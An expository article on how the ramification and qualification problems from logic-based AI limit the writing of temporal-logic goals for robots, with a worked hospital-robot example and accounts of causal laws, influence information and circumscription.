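# The ramification and qualification problems as limits on writing goals in temporal logic

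## What does it mean to give an agent a goal in temporal logic?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about what happens over time, such as "the door stays shut until the alarm stops". Engineers use it to tell robots and other artificial agents what to do. A person writes a formula, and a planning program or learning algorithm searches for behaviour that makes the formula true.

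Two old problems come with this practice. Researchers in artificial intelligence met both of them while trying to describe actions in logic.

The *ramification problem* concerns indirect effects. An action changes things that its description leaves out, because things in the world are connected. For example, someone who wheels a trolley down a corridor also moves whatever is lying on it, and nobody can list all such effects in advance.

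The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every condition that might make an action fail or a rule give the wrong result. For example, a key opens a lock unless the lock has frozen, someone has filled it with glue, or something else has happened that the rule's author did not write down.

Both problems return when the formula is a goal, since the agent optimises what the author wrote, gaps included.

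### States, actions and the frame assumption

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a computer program that would choose its actions by proving, in logic, that they lead to its goal. Such a program has to describe the world at a given moment, which McCarthy and Hayes called a situation and most later work calls a state. The program also needs *fluents*, facts whose truth can change from one state to the next, such as "the door is open". It also needs a description of what actions do. They wrote result(p, σ, s) for the state that comes about when person p carries out action σ in state s. Under one of their axioms, if a person stands at a safe with a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the state that results from the person opening it with that key.

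That axiom covers only the safe, so we can't conclude from it that the person still has the key afterwards. McCarthy and Hayes encountered this problem when they tried to prove that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will end up in conversation. The proof failed because none of their premises guaranteed that the caller still had a telephone after opening the phone book. They could add a premise for that, but every other pair of an action and a fluent might need one too. With n actions and m fluents, that could mean mn premises, so a world with 20 actions and 50 fluents might need a thousand, nearly all of them trivial. This is the *frame problem*. One of their suggestions was to describe an action by the fluents it changes and presume that all the others stay the same. That presumption is the *frame assumption*, and it took researchers until about the end of the 1980s to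 build it into logic without drawing false conclusions.

If the list of changes omits an indirect effect, the assumption will lead the program to wrongly conclude that the effect did not happen.

### Always, eventually, next and until

An axiom about an action relates one state to the next, but a goal often concerns a whole sequence of states. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on verifiable robots, explains that a goal about the final state omits requirements on how the robot gets there, such as avoiding some region while carrying an object.

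Linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, can express such requirements. It starts from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, and joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). To these it adds operators for time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define them on an infinite sequence of steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on:

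- X φ ("next") is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, with j no earlier than i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ ("eventually") is true at step i if φ is true at i or at some later step. It is shorthand for "true U φ".
- G φ ("always") is true at step i if φ is true at i and at every later step. It is shorthand for ¬F ¬φ.

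A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

Some of these operators don't mean quite what their names mean in ordinary speech. "Eventually" includes the present step and sets no deadline, so a robot that docks in a hundred years satisfies F docked. "Until" requires ψ to happen, so φ U ψ is false if ψ never happens, however long φ lasts. The operators can also be nested. GF kitchen requires a robot to visit the kitchen infinitely often, and G(request → F response) requires every request to get a response eventually.

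The position of a negation changes what a formula requires. G ¬epoxy requires a robot to always stay off an epoxy floor, while ¬G epoxy only requires it to be off the floor at some moment. Tumova and colleagues print the second formula in their example of a robot that should avoid the floor. This is evidently a slip, and an easy one to make, but a reader can catch it by comparing the formula with the English instruction. That comparison doesn't reveal the ramification and qualification problems, because they concern things missing from both the formula and the instruction.

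### From states of the world to sets of propositions

A *labelling function*, L, connects the states a robot moves through to the propositions in a formula. It assigns to each state the set of propositions that are true in it. If a robot's run passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, its *trace* is the sequence of sets L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …. Whether the run satisfies the formula depends only on this trace.

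The robot in the example by Tumova and colleagues operates on a floor with five rooms. The example uses eight propositions: one for each room, and one each for the epoxy floor, the wifi range and the charger. If the robot starts on the charger in the lab and drives to the kitchen, it produces {lab, charger, wifi}, then {lab, wifi}, then {kitchen, wifi}.

Someone must first choose the formula's *vocabulary*, the set of propositions it can use. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) notes that this choice depends on what the system can observe and do. If two states have the same label, no formula over that vocabulary can distinguish them. With the eight propositions above, a dry kitchen and a flooded kitchen have the same label. The designer can add a proposition for "the kitchen is flooded", but must first think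 of floods as a possibility.

### The hospital robot

A constructed example will serve from here on. A hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward and then returns to its charging dock. On the way it must keep out of certain areas. Its vocabulary has three propositions: *delivered* is true at a step when the robot hands over the medicine at the right ward, *docked* is true when the robot is on its dock, and *restricted* is true when it is inside a restricted area. The goal is

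F(delivered ∧ F docked) ∧ G ¬restricted

The formula means that the robot delivers the medicine at some step, is on its dock at that step or a later one, and is never in a restricted area. The two runs in the table differ only at step 1.

| Step | What happens | Label in run A | Label in run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot waits on its dock | {docked} | {docked} |
| 1 | It drives to the ward: by the public corridor in A, through an isolation unit in B | { } | {restricted} |
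| 2 | It hands over the medicine | {delivered} | {delivered} |
| 3 | It drives back by the public corridor | { } | { } |
| 4 and every later step | It stays on its dock | {docked} | {docked} |

Both runs are infinite because the last row repeats forever. Tumova and colleagues explain that, in a finite model without chance, if any plan satisfies a formula, then so does one of this shape, with a finite beginning followed by an endlessly repeated loop.

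Run A satisfies the goal. *Docked* is in the label of step 4, so F docked is true at step 2. *Delivered* is in the label of step 2, so "delivered ∧ F docked" is true there, which makes F(delivered ∧ F docked) true at step 0. The robot was also on its dock at step 0, but that does not count because it came before the delivery. The second half of the formula, G ¬restricted, is true because *restricted* is in none of the labels, including the one that repeats.

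In run B the first half of the formula is true for the same reasons. But the label of step 1 contains *restricted*, so ¬restricted is false there, G ¬restricted is false at step 0, and the whole formula is false. Nothing the robot does after step 1 can make it true. A robot that delivers the medicine and then stalls in the corridor forever also fails, because it never docks, but there is no step at which an observer could declare the goal lost. The requirement broken in run B is called a safety requirement (something must never happen), and the requirement to dock is called a liveness requirement (something must happen). Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi point out in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, a 2025 conference paper, that every temporal-logic constraint combines the two.

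Run A would still satisfy the goal if the robot had knocked over a drip stand at step 3, because the label for that step would still be { }.

### Maximising satisfaction probability

A real robot cannot simply pick run A, because wheels slip and people close doors. The standard model for this is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action, possibly at random, based on what has happened so far. Together, the process and the policy determine how likely any kind of run is. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues) defines the value of a policy π for a formula φ as the probability that π produces a trace satisfying φ. This *satisfaction probability* is usually written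 Pr(π ⊨ φ), and an optimal policy maximizes it.

Suppose the hospital robot can take either of two permitted routes, a public corridor or a service corridor. It completes its task in 96 runs out of 100 on the public corridor, where it sometimes gets permanently stuck behind beds, and in 98 on the service corridor. The optimal policy is therefore to take the service corridor. If the robot also wakes the patients who sleep along that corridor, its score is still 98, because each run counts as 1 if its trace satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise, and waking patients doesn't affect whether the goal is satisfied.

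A planner can compute the answer from the transition probabilities, but a reinforcement learner doesn't know them, so it tries actions, observes the next state, and restarts when it needs to. The agent in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) combines the two approaches by planning with its current beliefs about the environment's unknown dynamics.

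In either case the usual first step is to translate the formula into an automaton, an abstract machine that tracks progress. The hospital robot's automaton needs four states: "not yet delivered", "delivered but not yet docked", "both done" and "failed". Any label that contains *restricted* moves the automaton to "failed", where it stays. The algorithm then works with pairs of world and automaton states, so the same policy can send the robot towards the ward or the dock from the same spot in the corridor.

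Most reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less, and this discounting can change which policy is best. Alur and colleagues show this in a world of four states where the goal is simply to reach a particular state eventually. Whatever discounted rewards a designer chooses, even rewards that depend on history, there are transition probabilities for which the policy with the highest reward is not the one most likely to reach the goal. With these probabilities, the policy that is certain to succeed takes so long that a quicker, less certain one earns more. They also prove that, for goals of reaching something or staying safe, no learning algorithm has a guaranteed limit, known in advance, on how many of its attempts will fall short of a nearly optimal policy.

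In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) train agents on a discounted objective instead of satisfaction probability itself because they want agents that finish quickly, and they acknowledge that the result may not maximise satisfaction probability. Their agents still satisfied the more complicated test formulas in 86% to 100% of runs. "Maximiser of satisfaction probability" is therefore an exact description of a planner with a correct model, but only an approximate description of a trained agent. Apart from a preference for speed, the discounted objective covers nothing that the formula doesn't.

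### Why formulas, and who is using them

The usual alternative is to hand-write numerical rewards for the agent's actions. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, observes that this is hard when the objective is qualitative, and that careless rewards can lead to undesirable policies. For example, if the hospital robot gets 10 points per delivery and loses 5 for entering a restricted area, it scores higher by cutting through the isolation unit whenever that saves enough time for another delivery. Under the formula, a single entry is a violation regardless of how many deliveries the robot makes.

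Alur and colleagues give three more reasons. People find it more natural to state a property of the whole behaviour, such as visiting targets in a given order, than to spread it over individual moves. Someone else can check whether the finished policy meets the formula. And the learning algorithm can be given the formula at the start and use its structure, whereas it discovers rewards only by exploring. These seem like good reasons, but none of them concerns whether the formula is complete, and the independent check cannot reveal a clause that whoever wrote the formula forgot.

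Researchers are building such agents now. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on formulas that the agents had not seen in training, with simulated robots that had to reach some letters or coloured regions and avoid others. On tasks with a definite end, the best method succeeded in 94% to 100% of runs and the weakest in at most 4%. When one formula covered several robots, the best method's success rate dropped to between 69% and 80%. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) trains a simulated four-legged robot on goals in LTL. Its sample formula requires an agent to visit three places in order and never enter a fourth, and the reward can depend only on whether the whole run satisfied the formula.

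Users may not have to write the logic themselves. Schön and colleagues built a translator that turns natural-language instructions into LTL and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. Their running example is the instruction "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", which in LTL is F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. This has the same form as the hospital robot's goal without the return to the dock. They count a translation as correct if it is equivalent to the formula the user intended, so even a correct translation leaves out any requirement the user didn't think of.

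### Open and closed environments

How much an omission matters depends on the environment. In a *closed environment*, the model and the formula together represent every object, event and cause relevant to the task. In an *open environment*, relevant things can turn up that neither represents.

Guo and colleagues designed their test worlds to be closed. In the navigation tasks, only the letters or coloured regions matter, and the software identifies which propositions are true at each step. A physical setting can be closed too. Manganaris and colleagues trained a policy to move a robot arm to three targets in order while avoiding a wall and a table, then ran it on a real arm in a real storage cabinet. The simulated cabinet had exactly the same geometry as the real one, and little else was relevant to the task. The researchers leave larger mismatches between simulation and reality to future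 work.

A hospital is an open environment, where things can happen that nobody planned for. A visitor may sit down on the corridor floor, or a ward may move to another building over the weekend. Manganaris and colleagues mention a nursing robot that has to make its rounds in a fixed order unless someone notifies it of an emergency, but that is only one exception, and one they could foresee.

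## Why can the indirect effects of an action not be listed in advance?

Even in a closed environment, an action can change more than its description mentions. Most people would describe flipping a light switch as changing the switch's position. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, traces what might follow: a lamp goes out, someone in the dark room runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the television implodes and sets off the fire alarm. Anyone who tried to include all of these effects in the switch's description would have to do the same for every other action, and would still miss some.

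The person describing an action writes down only its direct effects, and the program works out the indirect effects, or ramifications, from general knowledge of how the world is connected. The ramification problem is how to get the program to do this. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) calls it the dual of the frame problem, because the aim is to avoid listing everything that changes rather than everything that stays the same.

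It isn't obvious where the effects of one action end. Thielscher informally suggests that a single step covers whatever happens until someone has a chance to intervene. If a person could still catch the chair, the step ends with the chair falling, and any effect on the television belongs to the next step.

### Two switches and a light

Thielscher's main example is a circuit with a battery, two switches and a light. It has three fluents: *sw1* is true when the first switch is closed, *sw2* is true when the second switch is closed, and *light* is true when the light is on. The light is on exactly when both switches are closed. We can write this as a *state constraint*, a formula that must hold in every possible state:

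light ↔ (sw1 ∧ sw2)

Here ↔ means "exactly when". Suppose the first switch is open, the second is closed and the light is off. If someone closes the first switch and nothing else changes, both switches will be closed with the light off, which violates the constraint. So at least one other fluent must change, and there are two ways to satisfy the constraint by changing just one.

| | First switch | Second switch | Light |
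|---|---|---|---|
| Before | open | closed | off |
| After, if the light comes on | closed | closed | on |
| After, if the second switch jumps open | closed | open | off |

Anyone who has used a light switch expects the light to come on, but the constraint is true in both of the last two rows. It implies that if both switches are closed, the light is on, and also that if the first switch is closed and the light is off, the second switch is open. Someone who walks into the room can use the second implication to work out the position of the second switch. But a program can get the wrong result if it uses that implication to predict the effects of closing the first switch.

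Requiring minimal change also fails to single out one of the two outcomes. One outcome changes *sw1* and *light*, and the other changes *sw1* and *sw2*. Neither set of changes contains the other, and they are the same size.

### Writing every effect out

Thielscher describes actions by *action laws*, each of which gives a condition and what the action changes under that condition. In a circuit this small, the person writing the laws could list the effects. To cover the light, they would replace the law "if the first switch is open, toggling it closes it" with two laws, one for when the second switch is closed and one for when it is open.

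Suppose that one main switch serves n sub-circuits, each with its own switch and light. The effect of toggling the main switch depends on the positions of all n + 1 switches. These have 2ⁿ⁺¹ combinations, and each combination needs its own law. Ten sub-circuits need 2,048 laws, and twenty need more than two million. In the frame problem that worried McCarthy and Hayes, the number of premises grows only as the number of actions times the number of fluents.

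So many laws are needed partly because each one has to cover the whole outcome. In a language that allowed a separate conditional clause for each light, about two clauses per light would be enough. But Thielscher's other objection would still apply: in the worst case, a single new constraint requires redefining every law. If an electrician wires a fan to the main switch, all 2,048 laws are out of date. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues make the same complaint about STRIPS, an early planning language. Adding a fluent for the light requires going back to every action and specifying what it does to that fluent.

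### Keeping as much of the description as possible

Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith introduced the *possible-worlds approach* in *Reasoning about action. I* (1988), for domains too rich for anyone to anticipate every situation. The program finds the ramifications of an action by revising its description of the world as little as possible. The description is a set of formulas, some of which, such as the state constraints, are protected. In the definition given in *Reasoning About Action II*, the program adds the direct effects of the action, keeps all the protected formulas, and keeps as many of the others as it can without a contradiction. If a robot moves a bookcase, the program drops the bookcase's old location but keeps the fact that a bird is on the top shelf, so the bird moves too.

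Sometimes there is more than one way to keep as much as possible. In the two-switch circuit, the program starts with ¬sw1, sw2, ¬light and the constraint, and then adds sw1. It must drop ¬sw1 and then either ¬light or sw2. Ginsberg and Smith keep only the formulas that all the results share, so the program can derive that the first switch is closed but not whether the light is on. According to Thielscher, they had noticed that a switch could change position like this but offered no solution.

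In *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, Winslett (1988) found a more basic fault in this approach. It minimises changes to the description of the world, when it should minimise changes to the world, so the answer depends on how the description is written. In the circuit, including ¬light in the description makes the answer worse, even though the formula is true and already follows from ¬sw1 and the constraint. Without it, the program has to drop only ¬sw1, and it correctly concludes that the light comes on.

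The approach can also produce false conclusions. In Winslett's example, Aunt Agatha has a robot that moves things around a living room with two ventilation ducts in the floor. She asks the robot to put the television on one of the ducts, and the program adds the sentence "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2". She then asks the robot to put it on duct 1, and later to take it off duct 1. Neither later request contradicts the added sentence, so the program keeps it and concludes that the television is on duct 2, when it could be anywhere except duct 1.

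Winslett's replacement, the *possible models approach*, compares states instead of descriptions, so the wording of a description no longer matters. It considers every state that satisfies the direct effects and the protected formulas, and rejects a state if another one makes only some of the same changes. But it still allows both outcomes of the two-switch circuit, and it allows six outcomes in Agatha's living room when the robot moves the television from a duct to the floor. In three of those six, the bird cage has also moved from one duct to the other. Winslett reduces the six to one by giving priority to keeping objects where they are, even if that means more changes in which ducts are blocked and whether the room is stuffy.

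### Ranking the fluents

A priority also determines the outcome in the two-switch circuit. If the program changes a light rather than a switch when either change would work, the light comes on. Several researchers developed methods of this kind, which sort the fluents into classes and keep one class stable by letting another change.

Thielscher objects that some fluents belong in two classes. He adds a third switch and a relay that pulls the second switch open when active. The first switch now connects the light when it is up and the relay when it is down. At the start, the first switch is down, the second is closed, the third is open, and the light is off. Closing the third switch should activate the relay, which should pull the second switch open.

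To satisfy the constraints, though, the program has to change another switch. It can open the second switch, as we expect, or flip the first switch up, which keeps the relay inactive and turns on the light. The ranking permits both because it treats all switches alike. The author could fix this example by putting the second switch in a lower class than the first, and the light in a lower class than both. But to find that arrangement, the author has to trace how effects travel through the circuit, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

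### From implying a change to causing it

*A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (McCain and Turner, 1995) argues that this background knowledge should be written as *causal laws* rather than state constraints. It counts a change as a ramification only if the action causes it, whereas earlier definitions counted any change that performing the action implied.

They write a causal law as φ ⇒ ψ, and it works in one direction only. The program may infer ψ from φ, but it may not infer ¬φ from ¬ψ. The two-switch circuit needs three laws:

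- sw1 ∧ sw2 ⇒ light
- ¬sw1 ⇒ ¬light
- ¬sw2 ⇒ ¬light

To test a possible outcome, the program takes the facts that are the same before and after the action, adds the direct effects, and applies the laws. It accepts the outcome if this produces exactly the facts in that outcome. In the outcome where the light comes on, the unchanged fact is sw2 and the direct effect is sw1. The first law gives light from these two facts, so the program accepts the outcome. In the outcome where the second switch jumps open instead, the only unchanged fact is ¬light. None of the laws gives ¬sw2 from ¬light and sw1, so the program rejects that outcome.

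This is an advance because the program now has a basis for selecting the right answer. But it still accepts only minimal changes, and Thielscher describes a case where this is too strict. He rewires the relay circuit so that, with the third switch already closed, closing the first connects both the light and the relay. He also adds a detector that stays on once it registers any light. When someone closes the first switch, the relay pulls the second switch open, so the light ends up off. But the light may have flashed before the relay acted, in which case the detector is on.

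There are therefore two possible outcomes, which differ only in whether the detector is on. The outcome with the detector on includes every change in the other outcome plus one more, so a program that allows only minimal change rejects it and infers that the detector must still be off. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues report that researchers now generally accept Thielscher's conclusion that a method should exclude changes that have no cause, which is not the same as minimizing change.

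### Causal relationships, one at a time

Thielscher's own method uses *causal relationships*, which have the form "ε causes ρ if Φ". Here ε and ρ are single facts and Φ is a condition. The two-switch circuit needs four of them:

- sw1 causes light if sw2
- sw2 causes light if sw1
- ¬sw1 causes ¬light
- ¬sw2 causes ¬light

The program tracks a *state-effect pair* (S, E), where S is the current state and E is the set of effects so far. A relationship applies when ε is in E, Φ is true in S, and ρ is false in S. The program then makes ρ true in S and adds it to E. It repeats this until it reaches a state that satisfies all the constraints.

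When someone closes the first switch, the direct effect gives the pair ({sw1, sw2, ¬light}, {sw1}). The state in this pair violates the constraint. Only the first relationship applies, and it gives ({sw1, sw2, light}, {sw1, light}). The new state satisfies the constraint, so the program stops. The second switch can't jump open because no relationship changes a switch.

The circuit with the detector takes more steps. The table shows one sequence, with the first and third switches closed throughout.

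| Relationship applied | Second switch | Relay | Light | Detector | Effects so far (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (direct effect only) | closed | off | off | off | sw1 |
| sw1 causes light if sw2 | closed | off | on | off | sw1, light |
| light causes detect | closed | off | on | on | sw1, light, detect |
| sw1 causes relay if sw3 | closed | on | on | on | sw1, light, detect, relay |
| relay causes ¬sw2 | open | on | on | on | sw1, light, detect, relay, ¬sw2 |
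| ¬sw2 causes ¬light | open | on | off | on | sw1, detect, relay, ¬sw2, ¬light |

In the last step, ¬light replaces light in E. If the program instead applies the two relay relationships first, the second switch opens before the light comes on, and the detector stays off. So the method finds both outcomes.

The program needs E because the state alone can be ambiguous. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they can't both be closed. If one is closed and someone closes the other, the one that was already closed should spring open. The program passes through the same state, with both switches closed, whichever switch the person closes, and only E shows which one it was.

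The main switch with ten sub-circuits needs 40 causal relationships, four for each sub-circuit, compared with 2,048 action laws. A new constraint adds relationships but does not change the existing ones. The number of relationships still grows exponentially in the worst case, but if each constraint involves only a few fluents, as Thielscher expects in most large domains, it grows in proportion to the number of fluents.

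Thielscher's procedure generates the causal relationships automatically from the state constraints and *influence information*, a list of pairs showing which fluents can directly affect which others. For the two-switch circuit, the pairs are (*sw1*, *light*) and (*sw2*, *light*). Having both switches closed and the light off violates the constraint. If *sw1* has just become true, changing either *sw2* or *light* would repair the violation, but the list pairs *sw1* only with *light*, so the procedure generates "*sw1* causes *light* if *sw2*".

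### A further effect or a forbidden action?

A violated constraint can mean that the action had a further effect, as in the cases so far, or that the action was impossible. Ginsberg and Smith consider a robot arm that tries to move a block to a place already occupied by another. Two blocks can't be in the same place, so perhaps the move fails, or perhaps the arm is strong enough to knock the other block aside. A potato in the tailpipe may stop a car from starting, but a potato in an exhaust nozzle is unlikely to stop the space shuttle from taking off. The constraint alone doesn't determine whether the action fails or has a further effect. Ginsberg and Smith therefore ask the person describing the domain to mark, for each action, the constraints that can block it.

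With causal laws, the choice is made by how the law is written. McCain and Turner imagine an emperor who decrees that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is yellow, and someone wants to paint the first one yellow too. Y1 and Y2 mean that the first and second blocks are yellow. If the decree is written as True ⇒ ¬(Y1 ∧ Y2), painting the first block yellow makes the second one lose its colour. If it is written as (Y1 ∧ Y2) ⇒ False, nobody can paint the first block yellow. Both laws exclude the same states. Neither represents a decree very well, because people are physically able to disobey one.

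The same constraint can imply an indirect effect of one action and prevent another action from succeeding. In another of Thielscher's examples, a hunter catches turkeys with a trapdoor, and the constraint is that a turkey on an open trapdoor is not alive. If the hunter opens the trapdoor while the turkey is on it, the turkey dies. If the trapdoor is already open and the hunter tries to entice the turkey onto it, the attempt should fail, because this turkey is too alert to step there. The direct effects of both actions lead to the same state, with a live turkey on an open trapdoor, so a causal law that makes the turkey dead in that state gives the wrong result for the second action.

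The relationship "opening the trapdoor causes death if the turkey is on it" gives the right result in both cases because Thielscher put the pair (trapdoor open, alive) in the influence information and left out (on trapdoor, alive). If the turkey were less alert, the influence information would have to be different, even though the constraint would be the same.

The choice remains in current work. Sharafi and Shahbazi (2026), in *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, study databases that combine stated facts with an ontology, which is a set of general definitions and constraints. An action inserts and deletes stated facts, and a reasoning program derives what follows from them. In one example, the ontology defines a person as cleared to enter a laboratory exactly when that person has had training and holds a pass. Issuing a pass to a trained person therefore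 clears them, although clearance doesn't appear in the rule for issuing passes. They prove that the indirect effects of an action are exactly what follows from the updated database, with no list of effects or causal rules as input.

The proof assumes that the updated database is consistent, but sometimes it isn't. Suppose nothing can belong to both class A and class B, and an action puts an object that belongs to A into B. A system could remove the object from A or refuse the action. Sharafi and Shahbazi show that both responses are compatible with the ontology, and they call the choice a domain policy that the ontology cannot supply. Their system only reports the contradiction. A modeller who wants the object removed from A has to write the deletion into the action's rule.

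In Thielscher's relay circuit, a modeller who states the switch positions as facts would have to list an indirect effect in advance, by writing into the rule for closing the third switch that the second switch may open. The system also still derives Q from a stated "P or Q" and a newly inserted "not P", which is the inference Winslett objected to in the example of Agatha's living room. Sharafi and Shahbazi acknowledge that Winslett's method would not derive Q.

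### Where the word "ramification" came from

Ginsberg and Smith credit J. J. Finger with naming the ramification problem, and Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues cite Finger's 1987 Stanford thesis as the source. Thielscher points out in a footnote that the thesis was about something else. Finger's ramifications were the logical consequences of a goal, which a planner can use to narrow its search. For example, if a robot has to finish on a dock in the basement, it has to finish in the basement, so the planner can discard every plan that ends on another floor. Ginsberg and Smith adapted the word to the effects of actions. In both senses, a program can find only the ramifications that follow from something an author has written down.

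### What the author has to supply first

Every method here that handles the two-switch circuit correctly needs an author to supply the direction of influence. The author may give it as a ranking, as causal laws, as influence information, or by deciding which facts to state and which to leave for the program to derive. Physics doesn't always determine the direction. Gustafsson and Doherty (1996), in *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, observe that a switch's position normally determines whether the light is on, but that an author might reverse this for an action such as "turn on the light".

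Thielscher gives an example with two switches in parallel, either of which can turn on the light. If "turn on the light" is treated as an action itself, its direct effect is that the light is on, and the ramification is that one of the switches has closed. To get this ramification, he adds the pairs (light, sw1) and (light, sw2) to the influence information. The wiring and the constraint are the same as before, but the list changes because the author has a different action in mind.

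The methods also need a fixed vocabulary. Thielscher defines a state over a fixed, finite set of fluents, and Sharafi and Shahbazi keep the ontology fixed while the facts change. Thielscher says in another footnote that nobody can expect a program to find an indirect effect if its description contains no hint of one. With three fluents, a program can correctly conclude that the light has gone out, but it cannot conclude that someone has fallen over a chair unless the author adds fluents for the person and the chair and connects them to the light.

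## Why can the conditions and exceptions of a rule not be listed in advance?

Even when all the effects of an action are known, it is still hard to state the conditions under which the action works. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, called this difficulty the qualification problem. He illustrated it with an old puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. The puzzle doesn't explain how boats work, so a program that solves it has to know that already. The simplest rule is that if things enter a boat at one point on the shore, someone propels it to another point, and the things get out, they will be at the second point.

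McCarthy calls the rule that a boat can cross the water too rigid to be true, because a rowboat may have a leak or no oars. If the rule's author adds those two conditions, a critic can demand more, such as that no passing hawk drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. Each such condition is a *qualification*. McCarthy wanted to write that a boat can cross the water unless something prevents it, without listing the possible obstacles in advance. But then the program needs a way to prove, or at least guess, that nothing prevents the crossing.

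A more familiar example, which Ginsberg and Smith also credit to McCarthy, is starting a car. Turning the key starts the engine only if the car has petrol, a connected battery and sound wiring, and if nobody has pushed a potato into the tailpipe.

McCarthy thought that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, though he had not worked out the details. For example, a telephone stays in the room unless something removes it, and nobody can list everything that might remove it.

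### Too long, unforeseeable, or too slow to check

"The conditions can't be listed" can mean several things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Sometimes the conditions and exceptions of a rule can't all be listed because there are too many to write down. General knowledge helps, since one constraint can replace many conditions. For example, "two blocks can't be in the same place" covers every pair of blocks and every place on the table.

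Saying that the conditions and exceptions can't be listed can also mean that nobody can think of every one. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) describes thinking of them all as often difficult if not impossible, and a more compact notation doesn't help. Nobody has proved the claim for the world at large. The evidence for it is that critics keep finding conditions that a list left out. The claim can be false in a closed environment, and early robots relied on that. *The Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 2001) gives the example of Shakey, which pushed toy blocks around in a setting where its builders didn't have to allow for unexpected disturbances.

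Finally, it can mean that an agent that had to verify every condition would never act, even if its list were complete. A driver could inspect the tailpipe before each journey, but Thielscher asks how the driver could be sure that nothing clogs it during the walk to the car door. Skipping the check is sensible only because potatoes in tailpipes are rare. Thielscher also describes a neighbourhood, suggested by Erik Sandewall, where a "tail pipe marauder" is at large. A driver who has left a car there for a while should expect that it may not start.

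Ginsberg and Smith divide the problem in a similar way, but where McCarthy has events that nobody has thought of, they have qualifications that the program's language can't express. These aren't quite the same, because whoever wrote the hospital robot's goal may know that corridors flood and still have no proposition for it. Conversely, a language with words for hawks, dropping and exhaust stacks can express McCarthy's condition before anyone thinks of it. Ginsberg and Smith set the limits of the language aside and work only on writing the conditions down and checking them.

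### Abnormality predicates

Thielscher's main example in the 2001 paper is a robot called Robbie that moves toy blocks around on a table. An idealised axiom gives the exact conditions under which a move is possible:

Poss(Move(r, u, v, w), s) ↔ u ≠ w ∧ v ≠ w ∧ Clear(u, s) ∧ On(u, v, s) ∧ Clear(w, s)

Under the axiom, robot r can move block u from v to w in state s exactly when u isn't w, v isn't w, nothing is on top of u, u is on v, and w is clear. A real robot will sometimes fail even when all of this is true, because the block sticks to the table, the gripper jams or the battery runs low. Such a failure contradicts the axiom, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the program can no longer reason sensibly about what happened.

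The standard remedy is an *abnormality predicate*, a catch-all symbol for "something unusual is wrong". Thielscher adds two such conditions to the right-hand side of the axiom:

… ∧ ¬Ab(Movable(u), s) ∧ ¬Ab(Functioning(Gripper-of(r)), s)

The move is now possible only if nothing unusual stops the block from moving and nothing unusual is wrong with the gripper. Neither condition says what the unusual thing might be. A separate formula can name a particular cause:

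GluedToTable(x, s) → Ab(Movable(x), s)

An author who later discovers another obstacle can write another formula like this one and leave the axiom for moving alone.

The abnormality predicate comes from McCarthy's *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984, final version 1986). He applied it to "aspects" of things because everything is abnormal in some way, and a bird that can't fly may still have feathers like any other bird. In his version of the blocks example, a block ends up where someone moves it unless it is abnormal in a particular aspect. A further axiom makes it abnormal in that aspect if something is on top of it, the destination isn't clear, the block is too heavy, or the destination is its own top. Even "clear" needs an exception, since McCarthy counts a place as clear when it holds only trivial objects, such as a speck of dust.

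### Assuming that nothing is wrong

So far the abnormality predicates have made the program more cautious. It can't conclude that a move is possible until it knows that nothing is abnormal, and its axioms don't establish that. McCarthy's answer is *circumscription*. His 1980 paper *Circumscription*, which gave the method its full treatment, describes it as jumping to the conclusion that the objects known to have some property are the only ones that have it. When the property is abnormality, the program assumes that nothing is abnormal except what its axioms require to be.

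We can state this using *models*. Here a model is a complete way for things to be in which all the axioms are true. One model is preferred to another if its abnormalities are only some of the other's. A model is minimal if no model is preferred to it, and the program accepts whatever is true in every minimal model. If A(ab) stands for the axioms, McCarthy's formula in its simplest form is:

A(ab) ∧ ∀ab′ [ A(ab′) ∧ ∀z (ab′(z) → ab(z)) → ∀z (ab(z) ↔ ab′(z)) ]

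The symbol ∀ means "for every", and ab′ is any alternative account of what is abnormal. Under the formula, the axioms are true, and any alternative that also satisfies them and counts nothing extra as abnormal is the same as the original account. The axioms therefore cannot be satisfied with only some of the original abnormalities.

Suppose that block A is on the table, that blocks A and B are clear, and that the program has no other facts. Circumscription then lets it infer that Robbie can move A onto B. If someone adds the fact that A is glued to the table, the conclusion no longer follows. This reasoning is *nonmonotonic*, meaning that a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction.

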